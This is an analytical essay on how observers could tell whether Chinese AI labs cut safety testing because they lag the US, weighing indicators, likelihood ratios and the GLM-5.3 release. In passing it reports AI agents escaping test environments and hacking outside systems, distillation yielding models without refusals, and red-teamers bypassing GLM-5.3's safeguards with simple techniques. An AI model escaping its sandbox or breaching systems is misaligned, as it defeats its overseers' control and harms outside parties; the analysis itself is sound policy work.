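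An observer should therefore count each scheme once, date it by when the conduct happened and record which rule it broke. Counts for the most recent years will always be too low, because many cases aren't public yet. Trade statistics are a better guide to chip smuggling because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. The Texas case was large, but it is worth only about 1.5 percent of the trade SemiAnalysis found for 2026 alone.

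### Does taking technology show recklessness?

Theft, smuggling and copying show that those responsible want to catch up and will break a rival's rules to do it. These acts are weaker evidence that the same people would break safety rules, because copying Claude mainly hurts Anthropic, while releasing a dangerous model could hurt the lab's own customers and bring trouble with its own government. Still, a lab that creates thousands of fake accounts has shown that it will deceive others for an advantage, so its safety claims deserve less trust.

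Leading companies also take material without permission. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). If both leaders and laggards do this, it is weak evidence that lagging makes a country careless.

Taking technology might even make a laggard safer. A lab that copies a method someone else has tried doesn't have to run the risky experiments that led to it. Smuggled chips could ease a shortage that would otherwise tempt a lab to cancel tests. But the lab could also use those chips to train a more dangerous system, which a laggard might be more tempted to rush out, as in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

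Copying bears most directly on safety when the copier gets a model's abilities without its safeguards. This hardly applies to Ding's files, because a chip blueprint doesn't contain a model's safeguards. It could easily happen in distillation. For example, a lab that wants a better coding model might ask Claude tens of thousands of coding questions and train on the answers. The lab would have no reason to ask about pathogens, so its training data would contain few examples of Claude refusing to help, and the new model would learn to code without learning when to refuse.

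The copier also misses what the original developer learned from months of testing and internal use. It may not know which situations made earlier versions misbehave, or which fixes worked.

Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but a lab can add its own. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid the subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to build a safeguard, though one that serves censorship.

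Existing test results don't settle whether copying another lab's model weakens safeguards. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers than leading American models did. That is the expected result if copying weakens safeguards, since Moonshot is one of the accused companies. But a lab that put little effort into refusals would get the same result without copying anyone. Two Chinese testers also found safety improvements in DeepSeek's newer models, which fit poorly with Anthropic's claim because DeepSeek was allegedly copying Claude during part of the same period.

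If a company passes some of its users' questions to Claude, as alleged, someone who tests its online service may be measuring Claude's refusals rather than those of the company's own model. Testing the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

Better evidence would come from comparing three models: the original, the suspected copy and the copier's previous model. Testers would give all three the same ability tests and the same dangerous requests, without guardrails. For Claude, they would need Anthropic's help. Suppose the results were these, with invented numbers:

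| Model | Score on a hacking test | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 95% |
| Suspected copy | 76 | 40% |
| Copier's previous model | 50 | 70% |

The copier would have gained most of the original's ability while its own safeguards got weaker. If the copier's previous model had also refused only 40 percent, copying would not have reduced the refusals. The lab would still have fallen below its earlier standard, because the new model would be much more dangerous but refuse no more often. Before blaming the copying, testers would also want to compare the lab with a similar one that had not copied anyone, in case refusals were falling across the industry.

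Anthropic's logs could also show how close to a model's release a lab was still collecting training data, which observers usually don't know. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax collecting data before the resulting model came out, and that when a new Claude model appeared, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If MiniMax was still collecting data for its own model two weeks before launch, for example, it had at most two weeks to train on the last of that data and test the result.

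## Telling recklessness from ordinary competition

A lab that leaves itself two weeks for testing may be reckless, or it may just be quick and well organised. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when an army moves towards a border, since it could be preparing an invasion or holding an exercise. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who worked for decades on warnings of attack, described in *Anticipating Surprise* how analysts draw up a list of indicators before a crisis, using logic, the adversary's doctrine and its past behaviour. This keeps them from deciding afterwards that whatever they happened to notice was a warning.

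Analysts can weigh the signs using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). They list every plausible explanation and assess how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits them all equally well has no diagnostic value. Heuer compared it to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. He also advised analysts to look for evidence against each explanation, because it is easy to find support for a favourite.

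### Rival explanations

Suppose a Chinese lab cuts its safety testing. Besides a state trading safety for speed, the observer's list should include at least these explanations, each with something it predicts:

- Domestic competition: the cuts follow launches by Chinese rivals.
- Better tools: the lab finishes the same checks in less time.
- A drive for economic growth: officials relax rules in other industries too.
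- Imitation: the lab drops a precaution after an American lab drops it.
- Habit: the lab tested little from the start, whatever the gap was.
- Disbelief in the risk: the lab's leaders were sceptical long before they fell behind.
- A planned strategy of following closely: the lab hurries at a steady pace and reacts little when the gap changes.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to both imitation and habit. Players responded to their rival's last move, and those who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later. A lab's record from before the gap widened is therefore worth finding, because a lab that has always been careless isn't reacting to falling behind.

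Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers the last explanation, a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. This account relies mostly on personal conversations, so it is not strong evidence of what Beijing intends. But it is useful for prediction, because if officials had planned for a lag of a year or more, they would have little reason to panic when the lag grew from six months to nine.

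Astral Codex Ten also reports and rejects an argument that America should keep its lead modest so that China doesn't panic and work harder to make its own chips. Even if that argument were right, this panic would show up as spending on chip factories, not necessarily as skipped safety tests.

### Combining the signs

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the observer narrows the list to four explanations and considers each equally likely. The observer then starts with a 25 percent probability that the state is trading safety for speed. The table gives the chance of seeing each sign under each explanation.

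| Sign | Trading safety for speed | Domestic competition | Better tools | Growth drive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans about leading the world | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Faster releases | 88% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Targets for wide use of AI | 72% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Arrests of chip smugglers | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.1 |
| A rule loosened just after the gap widened | 30% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 2 |
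| A lab abandons its own testing standard | 40% | 20% | 2% | 8% | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the average of the other three. The slogans have a ratio of 1, so the observer discards them.

The rest of the calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 25 percent suspicion is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The observer multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

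1. The three weak signs multiply the odds by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.45. The odds rise to 0.48, a probability of about 33 percent.
2. The loosened rule doubles the odds to 0.97, or about 49 percent.
3. The abandoned standard multiplies them by four, to 3.87, or about 79 percent.

Three signs that a newspaper might report barely change the estimate, while two more specific ones more than double it. Of the remaining 21 percent, the growth drive keeps about 11 points and domestic competition 9. Better tools keeps less than 1, because a lab with faster tests has no need to abandon its standard. The loosened rule doesn't help distinguish trading safety for speed from a growth drive, since it is equally likely under both. An observer who already knew that officials were relaxing rules in every industry should give it a likelihood ratio of 1.

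The result also depends on the observer's initial suspicion. The same five signs raise a 10 percent suspicion to 56 percent and a 50 percent suspicion to 92 percent. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, laggards take the greatest risks when they are close behind the leader and hostile to it, which is a reason to start higher for China than for a European country. The model doesn't supply a starting figure, so the observer should publish the one used and let readers change both it and the ratios. If the abandoned standard had a ratio of 2 instead of 4, for example, the final figure would be 66 percent.

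A more basic flaw is that the method treats the explanations as mutually exclusive. A lab could drop a test partly because of a Chinese rival and partly because officials worried about the United States. The observer can add a mixed explanation to the table, but it would predict nearly the same signs as its two parts, and the observer could seldom tell them apart from public evidence.

### Signs with a common cause

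Multiplying the ratios is correct only if seeing one sign wouldn't change how likely we thought the next one was once we knew why the lab was hurrying.

The two strong signs in the example could easily fail this condition. Suppose the regulator's looser rule makes a test optional, and the lab then abandons its own standard because nobody requires the test any more. Many labs would do that whatever the state's motive was. If the chance of the lab doing so is 60 percent when the state is trading safety for speed and 40 percent when it isn't, the lab's decision has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 once the observer knows about the rule. The final suspicion falls from 79 percent to 59 percent.

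Repeated reports of one event are a worse problem. If an observer reads ten articles about the same burst of Chinese releases and gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the ratios multiply to about 6.2, and the estimated probability of recklessness rises from 25 to 67 percent, even though the burst should count only once. Different signs can also share a cause, as when a crowded market produces faster releases, more filings and more launches around holidays. The observer should group signs that share a cause, assign one ratio to the group, and add a second only for evidence the first doesn't cover.

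### Before and after the gap widens

An observer can also find an event that widened the gap and compare safety practice before and after it. As with release intervals, the observer subtracts the leader's change from the laggard's to remove the effects of causes that both countries share. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

Suppose average testing time falls from 60 days to 30 in the laggard and from 90 to 65 in the leader. The changes are −30 and −25 days, so the laggard's testing fell by only 5 days more. In percentage terms the laggard looks worse, with a fall of 50 percent against 28. Had it cut testing by the leader's percentage, it would have ended at 43 days, which leaves 13 days to explain. (These numbers are invented.)

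Days are the better measure if the shared cause removed a fixed piece of work, such as one test that every lab has stopped running, and percentages are better if new tools sped up all testing by the same proportion. The observer should choose a measure before looking at the data, or report both.

The subtraction also assumes that the two countries would have changed equally without the event. Analysts can check this by looking at the years before it. If the laggard's testing time was already falling by 5 days a year more than the leader's, the event explains none of the 5-day difference over the following year.

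Finding a clean event is difficult:

| Event | Effect on the gap | What else could explain a change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Widened it | China was writing its first rules for generative AI, so there was little earlier practice to compare with |
| New American chip controls | Could widen it slowly | Stockpiles and smuggling delay the effect, and firms may see the rules coming |
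| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Appeared to narrow it | President Trump revoked Biden's testing order in the same month |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Revealed a hidden American lead | The model also showed that AI had become more dangerous |

An event that narrows the gap can help show whether the gap is why Chinese labs test less. If it is, they should test more, or at least stop cutting back on testing, when they catch up.

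The shortage caused by chip controls has no clear start date, partly because smuggling can soften it. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. An observer who compared the months just before and after a new rule might therefore be looking too early. But chip controls do offer an unusually good comparison group, because European developers also trail the American leaders and can still buy the chips. If testing fell in China but not in Europe, the fall would be hard to blame on global trends.

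Mythos Preview has the opposite problem. Its date is exact, but officials in Beijing learned two things from it. China was further behind than public models had suggested, which might make them hurry, and AI could now build sophisticated attacks by itself, which might make them careful. If the two reactions cancelled out, the observer would see no change and wrongly conclude that the gap had no effect. There is evidence of at least the second reaction. In the September essay, published in the journal of the internet regulator (the CAC), minister of state security Chen Yixin named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

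The gap in hacking ability may not have been growing at the time. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged in hacking by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Officials may have perceived a growing gap even though it was shrinking by this measure.

The leading country is also a poor baseline because its own safety record in 2026 was poor. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers about AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate one such breach, which involved OpenAI's models, because guardrails stopped the leading American models from helping. A serious incident at a Chinese lab would therefore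 be weak evidence that lagging makes a country careless, since American labs have had them too.

These failures could also distort the before-and-after comparison. If American labs had reacted by restoring their testing from 65 days to 90, the leader's change would be zero and the laggard's relative fall would be 30 days instead of 5, although the laggard had done nothing differently. An observer should end the comparison before such an incident, or show the results with and without the months that follow it.

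### Ranking the five indicators

Diagnostic value matters most, but a good indicator is of little use if nobody can observe it or if the people under observation can easily fake it. This ranking is a judgement about the evidence observers can realistically hope to get:

| Rank | Indicator | Diagnostic value | Availability | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing before release | High when a lab falls below its own standard | Low, as labs publish few results | Moderate, since a lab can choose what to publish but outsiders can retest open weights |
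| 2 | Government directives | Very high for an order that waives a check, low for anything else | High for published plans, very low for private orders | Easy, because officials can publish caution and order speed in private |
| 3 | Filing rules | Moderate if a rule loosens soon after the gap widens | High for the text, low for enforcement | Moderate, since a strict rule can stay in force while officials ignore it |
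| 4 | Release timing | Very low for release counts, moderate for the time from training to launch | High for launch dates, low for training dates | Launch dates are hard to fake, training dates easy |
| 5 | Espionage, smuggling and copying | Low, because stealing technology isn't the same as skipping tests | Moderate, and usually years late | Hard for the laggard to fake, though the leader's prosecutors can raise or lower the count |

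Testing ranks first despite poor data because it is the only indicator that measures the safety work itself. Directives would rank first if waivers were likely to leak. Release timing would move up to second if developers published the date they stopped changing a model.

The easiest evidence to collect is the least informative. Launches, filings and speeches are public, but few people outside a lab know which tests it skipped. An observer who builds an index from easily available evidence will mostly measure how active the industry is.

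### Secrecy, gaming and the observer's own bias

Once a lab knows which signs outsiders watch, it can change those signs without changing its safety work. For example, it can publish a preview earlier if outsiders watch the time between preview and official release, or publish easy tests to raise the count if they count published tests.

Signs that are expensive to fake, such as holding back a finished model while a rival gains customers, are more reliable. Outsiders can also choose some of their tests at random after the weights appear, so that the developer can't prepare for them. This conflicts with announcing the indicators in advance, but outsiders can instead deposit a sealed list with a third party and open it after the release. This proves that nobody changed the list, while keeping the developer from seeing it in time to prepare.

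Secrecy is harder to assess. ChinaTalk argues that a government could hide a frontier AI model more easily than it once hid mines and factories, because satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Researchers are harder to hide. China has few leading AI researchers and they know one another, so an observer could watch for several of them suddenly ceasing to publish or travel. That would at most show that a secret project existed, and a secret project can still test its models carefully. The researchers may also have joined a company that doesn't publish.

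Observers' own bias may be the hardest of these problems to notice. Someone who expects China to be reckless will tend to collect suspicious signs, and if every ratio on the list is above 1, the suspicion can only rise. The list therefore needs signs of caution, with ratios below 1. In the worked example, if a lab also delayed a profitable launch to finish its tests, an invented ratio of 0.5 for that sign would lower the suspicion from 79 percent to 66. Real candidates include DeepSeek's risk policy and Beijing's tighter rules in 2026, although promises are easy to make and should have ratios close to 1.

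Hiding the country also helps. One person can remove names and places from a set of directives, rule changes and test reports, and others can rate them without knowing which government or company each came from. If the raters found President Trump's revocation of Biden's testing order highly suspicious, they would have to either lower the ratio for such orders everywhere or raise their suspicion of the United States.

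### China's first Mythos-level model

Analysts can best avoid fitting explanations to events afterwards by choosing a future event, listing its possible outcomes and saying in advance what each would mean. A good candidate is how Beijing handles the first Chinese model that matches Mythos Preview at hacking. Speed and safety would conflict in that case, because publishing the model quickly would win users around the world but also arm criminals, including ones who might attack China.

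In mid-July 2026, ChinaTalk described three ways this could go:

1. "Let it rip": the lab publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Beijing tolerates the consequences but checks the hacking ability of later models before release.
2. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners: ministries and state companies get the model first, then trusted private firms, and the public gets a restricted version months later.
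3. A black box: the state keeps the full model for itself, perhaps for attacks on other countries, and lets the lab release only a weakened one.

Four of its writers gave their own probabilities:

| Writer | Let it rip | Chinese Glasswing | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

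They disagree about how the Chinese state works. Jordan thinks the benefits of openness are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a security state that doesn't want everyone to have hacking tools. Aqib was impressed that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 without visible official scrutiny. Lily worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the race. Irene thinks a hands-off approach would be out of character for Beijing, given China's history of secret strategic projects.

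These are forecasts of what Beijing will do, and an observer still has to decide what each outcome would imply about its motives. With invented probabilities, and a starting suspicion of 25 percent, the plan might look like this:

| Outcome | Chance if the state is trading safety for speed | Chance if it isn't | New suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published at once, with officials' knowledge | 40% | 20% | 40% |
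| Staged release while testing continues | 25% | 45% | 16% |
| State keeps the model secret | 35% | 35% | 25% |

Immediate publication only moderately raises the suspicion that Beijing is trading safety for speed, since Beijing might also allow it because it believes in open models or doesn't understand the danger.

The first plausible test came four weeks later. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

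The weights are now public, and Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. This outcome is closest to the first scenario. It included a brief stage that resembled the second, but the company apparently ran that stage, with no known role for the ministries. Aqib gave the first scenario the highest probability and Jordan the lowest, but one outcome is not enough to rank forecasters. The third scenario also remains possible, since a stronger secret model could exist.

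Whether GLM-5.3 was a Mythos-level model is in dispute. The Anthropic analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the model can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 on a test of building working attacks, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but well below the 78.0 of Anthropic's Fable 5. GLM-5.3 probably fell somewhat short of the threshold, but ChinaTalk had not defined it precisely enough to settle the question.

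Z.ai reused GLM-5.2's base model and made all the gains in later training. It wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A regulator that examined only new base models would have missed the jump.

The two-week delay was stricter than Z.ai's usual practice, which ChinaTalk describes as publishing weights within hours. But the model was also far more dangerous than its predecessor. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison is unequal because Anthropic keeps Claude on its own servers, where it can add filters. Still, the result suggests that the safeguards remained weak after two weeks of work.

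The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that the authorities had discussed new limits on overseas access at meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Z.ai published the weights anyway. Since officials had reason to pay attention, this suggests that Beijing tolerated the release. But it doesn't show that they knew how well the model could hack, which had surprised even its developer, or that they allowed the release because China was behind.

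Beijing published its response in October, when the weights could no longer be recalled. Its draft export controls would require advance registration for some exports, prohibit technology that generates malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This partly matches the end of the first scenario, in which Beijing allows one model's release and then tightens the rules, though the draft covers only exports.

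GLM-5.3's release falls between immediate publication and a staged release in the table of outcomes. A fair likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the release should barely change an observer's suspicion of recklessness. A clearer test would set a capability threshold in advance. For example, the test could apply to the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview's score of 57.2 percent or higher on CAISI's browser-attack test. The observer would then record who got access first, which tests the lab had finished and whether the regulator stepped in.

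The most telling detail would be why a period of caution ended. In ChinaTalk's second scenario, officials hold the model back until they see American models pulling further ahead. They add strong safeguards before releasing it, so they don't give up safety. If real officials ended the tests early and released the model without those safeguards because the gap had grown, they would be trading safety for speed, even though the release had begun as the most careful in China's history.
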